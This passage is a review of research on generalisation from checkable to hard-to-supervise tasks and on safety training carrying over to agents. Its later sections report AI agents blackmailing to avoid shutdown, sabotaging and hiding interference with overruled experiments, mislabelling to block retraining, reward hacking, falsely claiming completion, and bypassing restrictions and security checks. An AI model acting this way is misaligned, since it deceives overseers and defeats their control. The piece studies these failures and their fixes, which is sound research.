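$$\mathrm{SGR}=\frac{\text{Easy}-\text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard}-\text{Unsupervised}}$$

"Easy" and "Hard" are the test scores after learning from easy and hard questions, and "Unsupervised" is the score with no examples. If the model scores 50% without examples, 58% after easy ones and 60% after hard ones, the gains are 8 and 10 points, so the result is 8/10, or 80%.

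The figure was usually between 70% and 100%. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, for questions of any difficulty. One of their methods supports this explanation because it changes no weights and only places eight or ten worked examples in the prompt. Ten high-school questions can't teach a model college physics, so the model must have learned the physics in pretraining.

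People also label easy examples more accurately than hard ones. Even people who have a doctorate or are studying for one make errors on up to 40% of some specialised physics questions. When hard examples cost more or had more wrong labels, training on easy ones could produce a better model.

Hase reports in *CHAI Presentation* that the share of the supervision gap recovered fell from 74% to 57% when the test questions were much harder than the examples. He describes the aim as eliciting knowledge the model may already have, rather than teaching it something new, so the results provide little evidence about problems whose solutions appear nowhere in pretraining.

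### Judging a solution instead of producing one

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model that judges solutions transfers better than one that writes them. They used MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to 5, and gave their models answers and solutions only for levels 1 to 3.

Models that learned to write solutions from the easy levels did slightly worse than models that learned from all five levels. The largest gap was 3.2 percentage points, for a model with 34 billion parameters that scored 32.2% when trained on the easy levels and 35.4% when trained on all five.

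The researchers also trained evaluators on the easy levels. An evaluator estimates whether each step of a solution is correct, so it can help choose among many attempts at a hard problem. Suppose a model writes five solutions. Three give the answer 12, and the evaluator scores them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. Two give 15, with scores of 0.7 and 0.6. A majority vote picks 12, but a vote weighted by score picks 15, by 1.3 to 0.5.

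This kind of selection improved results, especially at levels 4 and 5. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the larger model reached 52.5%. The evaluator could also supply rewards for reinforcement learning on hard questions without answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 34.0%, and Sun and colleagues found that such training could beat methods that used answers to problems at every level.

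An evaluator may transfer well because a hard solution consists of many steps, and a single step can look much like one in an easy problem. But the headline scores slightly overstate the transfer because the test covers all five levels. If the test has the same mix of levels as the full dataset, about 45% of its problems are at levels for which the models had human supervision.

### Hard for people, hard for models

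More recent work has found much weaker transfer. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) that earlier studies measured difficulty badly, because the questions people find hard are often not the ones models get wrong.

They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, with language models as the students. Each model has an ability $\theta$, each question has a difficulty $\beta$, and the chance of a correct answer is

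$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

Kordi and colleagues estimated the abilities of models and the difficulties of questions from the published results of more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 3. The estimated difficulties had little relation to human ratings of difficulty. In one mathematics dataset, GSM8K, questions with more reasoning steps tended to be harder for models (a correlation of 0.49), but in another, MATH, there was almost no relationship (−0.08).

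The researchers then sorted each dataset into ten bins of increasing difficulty, fine-tuned seven models on one bin at a time and tested them on the others. The gains were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes a model did worse than before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many academic subjects, training on the easiest bin helped with other easy questions, but performance dropped quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range.

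Better measurement of difficulty probably explains part of the disagreement. If human ratings poorly predict what is hard for a model, a "hard" test contains many questions that are easy for the model, and transfer to it looks better than it is. Dividing questions into ten difficulty bins also allows larger gaps in difficulty than dividing them into two or three.

But the studies also measured different things. Kordi and colleagues compared each model with its own score before fine-tuning, whereas Hase and colleagues compared easy training with hard training. If a model scores 70% without training, 71% after easy training and 71.2% after hard training, easy training adds only one percentage point, but that is 83% of the gain from hard training. The two papers' findings could therefore seem to conflict even if both are correct.

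The fine-tuning sets were also small. The science dataset ARC has 1,170 questions, or 117 per bin, and the models had already been tuned to follow instructions. Training on ARC produced almost no gain on any bin, possibly because 117 questions were too few to improve these models at any difficulty. The other datasets give stronger evidence, because training on one bin did help on bins of similar difficulty, and the gain shrank as the gap in difficulty grew.

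### Longer problems and new strategies

A question can be harder because it needs more of the same steps or because it needs an idea the model wasn't trained to use. Written exams mix both kinds of difficulty, but researchers can separate them by generating problems with a program.

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, generated word problems that require either making a chain of deductions or adding up several quantities. They trained small models by reinforcement learning on chains of up to 5 steps and totals of up to 10 quantities, then tested them on much longer problems. The paper mainly tested whether models learn more when trained on the easiest problems first.

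| Model and test problems | Before training | Trained in random order | Trained on easy problems first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.2 1B, chains of 11–18 steps** | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| **Llama 3.2 3B, chains of 11–18 steps** | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| **Llama 3.2 1B, totals of 16–19 quantities** | 0% | 53% | 52% |
| **Llama 3.2 3B, totals of 16–19 quantities** | 10% | 87% | 85% |

The order made no consistent difference, but the training produced large gains on problems well beyond those the models had practised. The training method also mattered. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written solutions, sometimes made it worse at long problems. Mordig and colleagues suggest that imitation teaches the structure of particular problems, while reinforcement learning encourages a model to search for a solution. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, which may be another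 reason their results were weaker.

Even after reinforcement learning, the smaller Llama had not fully learned the rule. It got 90% of five-step chains right. At the same error rate per step, it would have got between 68% and 79% of the longer chains right, depending on their length. It got 27%, so the longer chains must have caused errors that the short ones did not.

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied problems that take more than extra steps to solve. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on 1,000 generated problems at a time and tested three kinds of transfer.

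Gains on harder versions of the same problem varied by subject. Training on the two lowest levels of a logic puzzle raised accuracy by 61 points at those levels and 53 points at higher ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. For problems about greatest common divisors, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%. Accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3%, even after training on levels 1 to 4.

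Models improved much less on problems that combined two skills. In most pairings, the gain was small or zero, although the models had improved a great deal at the skills themselves. For example, learning to find common divisors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials did not help a model find the common divisor of two polynomials.

The hardest test required a new strategy. One training problem asks how many five-letter words can be made from a few tiles, which a model can solve by listing cases. The matching test problem asks for the number of $n$-letter words when there are three different letters and $n-1$ tiles of each. Listing cases becomes impractical as $n$ grows, but a model can instead count all $3^n$ combinations and subtract the three that repeat a single letter $n$ times, which gives $3^n-3$. On most problems like this, accuracy stayed near zero after training. On one type it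 fell from 70% to 40%, apparently because training had strengthened the familiar method.

The results on the generated problems suggest that models transfer best when the hard problem repeats skills they have practised, and worst when it needs something new. To predict transfer to an ungradable task, a developer therefore has to know whether the task needs something new, and that may be hard to tell without knowing how to do the task.

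### The same problem in different words

Checkable training problems are often written as code or formal mathematics, while people describe their own problems in ordinary language. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a skill carries over from code or formal mathematics to ordinary language when the difficulty stays the same.

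The main task was planning. Suppose pasta takes 10 minutes to boil, a sauce takes 15, and combining them takes 5. A cook who does the first two jobs at once needs 20 minutes. The researchers wrote each planning problem in three forms that can all be solved by the same calculation: a description like this one, a graph of steps and durations, and a computer program with its input.

Models trained on graphs or code became good at that form but did not reliably improve on the descriptions. This held for four training methods, three model families and several model sizes. Training on graphs first and descriptions second did help. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 78.2% this way, compared with 69.8% after the same amount of training on descriptions alone and 43.1% with the order reversed.

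Practice on the checkable form was therefore useful preparation, but the model still needed graded examples in the target form. Lin and colleagues had those examples, but the second stage of their method would be impossible for a task that nobody can grade. It is also unclear how far the result applies to larger models, which they did not train because those models could already do the planning task reasonably well.

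### A weak model as the teacher

Easy-to-hard studies assume that people can label some of the problems correctly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where people have to supervise a model on work beyond their own ability, so some of their labels are wrong. The OpenAI researchers used a small model in place of the people.

The experiment has three stages:

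1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The result is the performance gap recovered:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak}}$$

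If the weak teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, then PGR is $10/20=0.5$. A student that only matched its teacher would have a PGR of 0.

A student can beat its teacher because pretraining has already given it good features for the task. The teacher's labels only have to indicate which task to do, and a rule that fits the task may be easier for the student to learn than the teacher's particular mistakes.

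Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. On 22 sets of language questions, PGR was above 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was near zero with the weakest teachers but could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size. Results were worst for reward models trained on people's preferences between chatbot responses, where PGR was usually about 10%.

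Each kind of task improved with a different method, and no method worked for all of them. For the language questions, the researchers rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For chess, a chain of models worked better, each teaching a slightly larger one. For the chatbot preferences, it helped to train the student on the conversations first, without the ratings.

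PGR can also make training look more useful than it is, because it compares the student with its teacher and not with its own accuracy before training. Hase and colleagues used the untrained model as their baseline for this reason. If the student in the example could already score 72% before training, PGR would still be 0.5, but training on the weak labels would have lowered its accuracy by two points.

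Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. A future model that has read a vast amount of human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes, so it could learn to copy its supervisors more easily than these students copied a small model. Also, pretraining text probably contained questions like the test questions, but it may contain no examples of superhuman abilities. They partly addressed the second concern by testing image models pretrained without labels, and still recovered about 40% to 60% of the gap.

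### Researchers who have the answers

Both kinds of experiment require researchers to know the correct answers to the hard problems. Without those answers, researchers could not establish the ceiling or score the student, so they could not calculate either measure. The experiments therefore measure transfer from one set of gradable problems to another, and a developer has to assume that the same pattern holds for problems that cannot be graded.

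Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against correct answers during development, though they held out about half of the language tasks and their largest model. Their student models began to copy the teacher's errors before finishing one pass through the data. Stopping training at the best point improved performance significantly, but they needed the correct answers to identify that point. A developer training a model on work that cannot be graded could not choose a method or a stopping point this way.

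Kordi and colleagues' ten bins give a curve of how transfer changes as the gap grows, which a developer could try to extend beyond the last bin. But the curve differed between datasets and model families. On GSM8K, for example, Qwen models transferred moderately well across the bins, while Llama models hardly transferred at all. A developer extending the curve to a new kind of task would have to guess which of these patterns the task will follow.

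### Training proxies

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research. Each generation of agents would help estimate the probability that the next one is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. The lack of answers to check against is central to the paper's argument that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

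The argument starts from a distinction between crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy tasks, which do not. Proving a theorem is a crisp task. A fuzzy task may still be easy to supervise. For example, people can't say exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet they recognise one reliably. The difficult tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one.

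Training on human ratings doesn't solve this problem, because the errors that remain will be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Later experiments expose such mistakes in many sciences, but in alignment an overconfident estimate could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

One alternative is to train on a proxy. In Bowkis and colleagues' example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Success on the proxy might carry over to the true task, because an agent that predicts the results well may have learned what makes models behave as they do. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the agent has learned to predict a flawed measurement, and its score on the proxy would look just as good.

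The case for a proxy depends on three claims:

1. Good performance on the proxy reliably indicates good performance on the true task.
2. This connection still holds when the inputs change between training and deployment.
3. The performance itself survives that change.

Bowkis and colleagues are less worried about the second and third claims, because a developer can keep training the agent on data from deployment. This may be too optimistic about the second claim. Continued training needs correct answers, and for a hard-to-supervise task these are available only for the proxy. The agent could therefore keep up with changes in the proxy while getting worse at the true task without anyone noticing.

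They see two ways to validate a proxy. Researchers could develop a theory of generalisation, supported by experiments, that is good enough to predict when transfer will work. The studies above are a start, but their results still differ on how far transfer reaches, even in arithmetic and school science. Or researchers could find a way to evaluate the true task. Scalable oversight aims to do this by breaking a hard judgement into easier ones. If it succeeded, developers might still train on the proxy because it required fewer resources, but they could check whether the training had transferred to the true task.

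Measures of transfer can themselves become proxies. Bowkis and colleagues note that AI agents already try to improve alignment metrics, including performance gap recovered. Humans designed that metric and can criticise it, as Hase and colleagues did with its baseline. If agents later design their own metrics, a hidden flaw in one could affect every result that relies on it.

### The case for broad training

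A more hopeful view is that models will generalise to work that is hard to supervise if developers keep training them on a widening range of checkable tasks. Bowkis and colleagues associate this view with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

Several of the experiments offer some support for the view that training on checkable problems helps with uncheckable ones. Mordig and colleagues' models learned from short problems to solve much longer ones through reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the kind of training this view relies on. Sun and colleagues' evaluators improved results on problems for which they had no human supervision. If easy examples mostly draw out abilities that a model already has, as Hase and colleagues think, training on checkable tasks only has to get the model to apply what it knows to the uncheckable ones.

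The experiments that found poor transfer are also limited evidence against broad training, because they trained models on narrow sets of problems. *OMEGA* trained its models on 1,000 problems of one or a few types, and Kordi and colleagues trained theirs on a single bin of a single dataset. A model trained on one type of puzzle can do well by learning a method for that puzzle, whereas a model trained on thousands of different tasks may gain more from habits that help with all of them, such as checking each step. None of these studies trained a model on a broad mixture and then tested it on a kind of task missing from that mixture.

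Supporters can also point out that models already do well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can train on it directly, and they think this training explains the results better than transfer from mathematics or code does. This is plausible, but they cite no experiment that separates the two explanations. A developer could run one by removing all feedback on writing from a model's later training and measuring how much of the skill remained.

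They also cite signs that behaviour gets worse as tasks get harder. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. In OpenAI's evaluation, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task in 29% of samples. Both companies train on a wide range of tasks, and the figures show that this had not made these models reliably honest about work they could not do, though they don't show that broad training fails to generalise.

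The two sides disagree mainly about whether hard-to-supervise work needs the same skills as checkable work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of stand-in task that could help settle this. Some tasks are easy for experts to grade but hard for anyone else, so researchers could train a model using only non-experts' judgements and have experts mark the results. Other tasks come from research that finished after the model's training data end. The model would judge a question as it stood when it was still open, and researchers could compare that judgement with what the research eventually found. The questions that research has since answered are probably the easier ones, as with the hard sentences that mathematicians eventually prove.

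## Safety training in chat, used in agents and long tasks

Developers rely on transfer for safety as well as skill. They train a model to behave well in some situations and expect it to behave well in others. The best-documented case where this fell short is Claude 4, a family of models Anthropic released in 2025. Nearly all of its safety training consisted of chat conversations, but people also used the models as agents, which act through tools to do things like send emails or run code.

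Researchers exposed the problem by putting models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model reads that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 of 100 runs of one version, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame, in *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). The researchers deliberately left the model few alternatives, so this figure doesn't describe ordinary use. They call the behaviour agentic misalignment, meaning that an agent takes a harmful action to protect itself or its goal.

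### Three explanations for the blackmail

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic investigated. They started with three possible explanations:

1. The safety training had rewarded this kind of behaviour by mistake.
2. Other training, such as training for coding, had generalised badly.
3. The safety training had a gap. It hadn't taught the models how to act in such scenarios, so they fell back on what they had learned in pretraining.

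They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Pretraining text includes a lot of science fiction in which an AI turns on its makers. On this account, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go.

If that is right, the model should behave worse when the prompt lacks cues from its safety training. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by changing the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under other names than as "Claude", the name used in its safety training. But it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude, so the change of name explains only part of the misbehavior.

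The researchers also changed the behavior the model would fall back on. They trained a base model, which had only been pretrained, on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other test scenarios. After the same generic chat training, this model took significantly fewer harmful actions than one that hadn't been trained on the stories.

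Finally, they argued that if reinforcement learning had caused the problem, more of it should make the problem worse. When they trained several versions of a smaller model with reinforcement learning, alignment improved even in the baseline version. However, the training environments targeted harmlessness, so the result is evidence against the first explanation but provides little evidence about the second, which concerns training for other abilities.

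Other research suggests the second explanation is at least possible. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), fine-tuning a Llama model on synthetic records of tool use raised its rate of leaking information in a similar test from 4.6% to about 24%. Removing the harmful actions from the records hardly changed the result.

A successful remedy does not prove what caused the problem, since training on good stories might offset damage from some other part of training. The name experiment is more direct evidence for a gap, as is an experiment in which Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to chat-based safety training. The tools were never useful and the users' requests stayed the same, but models trained on a mixture that included these environments improved faster on the agentic tests. The effect was small but significant, which suggests that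 some of the gap came from what the training prompts looked like.

### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

Researchers outside the large AI companies have measured the same gap in models that anyone can download. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each harmful request came in three matched forms: as plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus extra pressure to comply. Fixed rules identified unsafe tool calls, such as a request for protected patient data. The main measure counts only requests that the model had refused in chat:

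$$\Delta=\frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

The table gives $\Delta$ without the extra pressure. The last column covers only the prompts that came with explicit safety reminders.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | $\Delta$ | $\Delta$ with safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3, 14B** | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| **Mistral, 7B** | 44% | 29% | 23% |
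| **Llama 3.1, 70B** | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| **Gemma 3, 27B** | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| **Command R, 7B** | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of harmful requests in chat, but Qwen's refusals failed to carry over to tool use more than twice as often as Llama's. Command R's low figure is misleading because the model called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

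The prompts with tools also named particular tools to use, so the different wording may explain part of the gap. False alarms are unlikely to explain much of it, since the rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs. The models are smaller and older than the leading ones of late 2026.

Looking for a cause, Gupta and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguished harmful from harmless requests in chat. Weaker activity along this direction predicted unsafe tool calls in all five models. But when they restored the activity to its level in chat, most models still made most of their unsafe calls. Where this reduced unsafe calls, it did so mainly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

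Refusals learned in chat can carry over to tool use. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), training models to refuse in plain text, with no tools involved, cut harmful tool use by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points in three models. The same method did not work cleanly in every model, and each result comes from a single training run. A developer therefore can't tell from chat tests alone how a model will behave with tools.

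### Training close to the test and far from it

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to fix the problem by training on scenarios like the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of situations in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option. This had surprisingly little effect, although every example showed the right behaviour in a similar situation.

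Next, they changed the reasons the AI gave. While generating the transcripts, they added an instruction to the system prompt, such as one to think carefully about the role of AI and to oppose deception, then removed it before training. The AI still turned down the unethical option, but now it usually explained why. In one transcript, it reasoned that changing performance data would falsify records, and that it should openly object to being judged unfairly.

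In the third dataset, by contrast, a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma, and the AI only gives advice. For example, a security specialist at an electricity company asks whether automatic defences should be able to affect more of the grid without human approval. The AI declines to pick a number, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests ways to respond faster while keeping people involved in the most serious decisions.

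The table shows how often the model took the harmful action, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | none | 22% |
| **Scenarios like the test, unethical option avoided** | 30 million | 15% |
| **The same kind of scenarios, with better reasoning** | about 30 million | 3% |
| **The same, with more examples** | 85 million | 1% |
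| **Advice to users** | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data gave the same result as training on a set 28 times as large. Much of the benefit came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%, so advice data of ordinary quality barely helped.

### Why unlike training data is better evidence

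A developer also has more reason to trust a passing result after training on the advice data. A model trained on scenarios like the test would probably pass even if it had learned only a narrow rule, such as "don't take the unethical option in a scenario built like this", instead of a general principle. If a model trained on advice had learned only a narrow rule about giving advice, it would probably fail, because the test requires it to act.

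We can put invented numbers on this. Suppose the two possibilities start out equally likely, and a model with the general principle passes 95% of the time. If a model with the narrow rule passes 90% of the time after training near the test, a pass raises the probability of the general principle only from 50% to

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.90}\approx 51\%$$

If a model with the narrow rule passes only 10% of the time after training on advice, a pass raises the probability to

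$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.10}\approx 90\%$$

Results from wider audits fit this reasoning. Anthropic's automated assessment covers many kinds of misbehaviour, most of them unlike the blackmail scenario. Training on scenarios similar to the blackmail test lowered the blackmail score but did not reduce misbehaviour in held-out audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on an older version of the assessment.

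Something similar happened in a released model. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very unlike those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

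Training on scenarios similar to the test also makes the test less useful, because a low blackmail rate is then only weak evidence of how the model behaves in other situations.

The advice data somewhat resembled the test, however. The process that generated them began with a description of the problem, an AI willing to take extreme action for its own interests. Many of the users could reach their goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight, which is the same temptation the AI faces in the test. Kutasov and colleagues also compared many datasets on the same tests, so the best dataset's score may be partly due to luck.

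A second company's results make luck a less likely explanation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in an informal research update that it had trained Gemini 3 Flash on similar one-turn advice and tested it in four unfamiliar settings, including the blackmail-style scenarios and a long conversation with a client who had delusions. The model improved in all four, by varying amounts.

The team also saw a trained behavior transfer too broadly. It trained a model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, using examples that each looked reasonable. The model began asking for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

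### Explaining the rules before showing examples

Examples of good behaviour often fit several rules, like the strings of parentheses that models could classify either by nesting or by counting. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model the intended rule by explaining it first. After pretraining, they trained the model on documents that discuss its "spec", a description of how it should behave and why, and then fine-tuned it on examples.

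To demonstrate the method, researchers trained two copies of a small Llama model on identical conversations that taught them to prefer cream cheese to Brie, among other choices. They had first trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

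Li and colleagues then used the method against agentic misalignment. The training examples were single-turn conversations without tools, so the models had to transfer what they learned to acting as an email agent. The comparison method trained models on similar conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents.

| Model | Before | Conversations with reasoning | Documents, then conversations |
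|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5, 32B** | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| **Qwen3, 32B** | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to this result. But the advantage of adding documents may disappear with more training. With up to 80,000 examples, Qwen3 reached nearly zero whether or not it had first been trained on the documents, as long as the examples included reasoning. At that point, the test was too easy to distinguish the two methods.

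Explaining the reasons for rules also made the models less likely to reinterpret them to justify harmful actions. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time when the spec contained only rules. Adding more detailed rules reduced the rate to 12%, and adding explanations reduced it to 2%.

Anthropic's production-style experiments had similar results. Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training the model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

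OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. The company trained one model on about 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which AIs behave well, another on scenarios in which they behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training. On questions similar to the scenarios, the models ranked as expected. On realistic chat tests, the first two mostly scored about the same, and on agentic tests the three did not differ significantly on average.

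These results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI's documents described what various AIs did, while Li and colleagues' documents explained one model's own rules. Li and colleagues also followed the documents with examples of good behaviour, and found that the combination mattered. OpenAI did find that the model trained on good behaviour did better on one blackmail test than the model trained on bad behaviour. A developer who ran only that test would have been more optimistic than the other tests justified.

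Google DeepMind also had mixed results. Its team worked with documents for many weeks without success and often made the model less capable. The early models could state the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

### Rewards that work against the safety training

Safety training usually has to survive further training that rewards other things. One danger is reward hacking, where a model earns a reward without doing the intended task, for example by writing code that only passes the tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (November 2025) studied reward hacking in production training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Khursheed, Morris and Roger cite that work as an example of coding environments that accidentally reward cheating, and ask whether prior training in good character would protect a model.

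Researchers used documents, examples and reinforcement learning to teach gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, a constitution that included rules against causing harm and against gaming evaluations. They then rewarded the model for breaking those rules.

In one experiment, researchers rewarded a character-trained model for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems. Halfway through, it gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests in this form, compared with 82% for a version without the character training. By the end, the two rates were about equal. In 92% of its harmful answers, the character-trained model reasoned that its rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the other version.

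In a second experiment, the character-trained models learned to cheat on coding tasks. They still cheated less than the ordinary model on written tasks unlike these, so the character training had some lasting effect, but not on the coding tasks, where the rewards opposed it most directly.

Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between rules with reasons and rules without them, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. But the reasons in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment were unusual. One constitution justified avoiding harm as a way to protect America's lead in AI. In another, the only reason the rules were binding was that the constitution assigned them. A constitution with ethical reasons might have held up better, though this experiment gives no direct evidence of that. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in environments that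 encourage it.

### New scenarios for agents

By 2026, the original blackmail test had become much less informative. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested models from four developers on published versions of the blackmail and corporate-espionage scenarios, and none carried out the harmful action. The paper attributes this to the scenarios having been public for so long, and calls for harder, less widely known tests.

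Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures in simulations and found four: secretly sabotaging an experiment, helping to cover up fraud, giving false labels to other models' behaviour, and coaching an employee to leak confidential information.

In the sabotage scenario, a model has objected to an experiment on another AI, and the project's leaders have overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Claude models trained with Anthropic's newer methods never hid their interference, but some often blocked or changed the experiment without permission and then told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2.

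The labelling test is a cleaner experiment because only one sentence changes. Claude Opus 4.8 was asked whether another model had followed its instructions, when that model had refused on ethical grounds. Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time when it was told that the correct label would be used to train such refusals away, but only 3.3% of the time when it was told that the opposite label would be used for this. A stricter definition of "compliant" also prevented most of the errors.

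These failures differ from the original blackmail because the models were often acting on an ethical objection. They could have openly refused, but instead they deceived people or overrode their decisions. Training a model to recognise an ethical problem may not teach it what to do next.

The rates are rough estimates. Even a model with no failures in 20 runs could have a true failure rate of up to about 16%, based on the interval that Lynch and colleagues report. They also adjusted the scenarios while testing particular models, so the results can't support a general ranking of models. They have published the transcripts, so outsiders can check how they judged individual runs.

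A model's behaviour may also depend on whether it recognises a test. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which suppressing the internal activity associated with this recognition raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate on the original test from 0% to about 7%. Anthropic had trained this model on similar scenarios, so part of its apparent improvement depended on activity that might be absent in real use.

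Real use has exposed other gaps. Exame describes a report that Anthropic published in October 2026 on unintended actions on real websites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to demonstrate how to interact with web pages. It found a page about an unsolved murder, made up a tip and sent it to the police, whose system classified it as spam. The instructions banned several sensitive actions but did not mention submitting forms.

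### From short tasks to long ones

An agent that behaves well for ten minutes may not do so for ten hours. One reason is simply that it has more chances to go wrong. If each step has an independent probability $p$ of an unwanted action, the chance of at least one in $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p=0.001$ per step, the chance of at least one failure is about 2% over 20 steps and 86% over 2,000. Developers could predict that increase from short tests, unless $p$ itself changed during a long task, for instance because the model lost track of its instructions. The predictor tested on two weeks of thought and used for ten has the same problem.

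OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes both problems in a model built to work alone for long periods. The company had given some of its staff monitored access to the model, but paused access after seeing unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed.

In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on an internal channel, but the instructions for a public benchmark called for submitting them publicly. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got past the restrictions meant to keep it off outside sites. Earlier models had stopped when they met such restrictions, but this one kept trying for an hour. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a security check that had blocked it.

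Tests of shorter tasks could easily miss this. A model that stops at the first obstacle looks safe whether it follows the restriction or lacks persistence, and the difference becomes visible only when a more persistent model meets the same obstacle.

OpenAI made four changes:

1. It built new evaluations from the failures it had seen.
2. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, after finding that its models became worse at this as tasks went on. The model then stayed aligned for longer.
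3. It added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result.
4. It made it easier for users to inspect and control long sessions.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. The company restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

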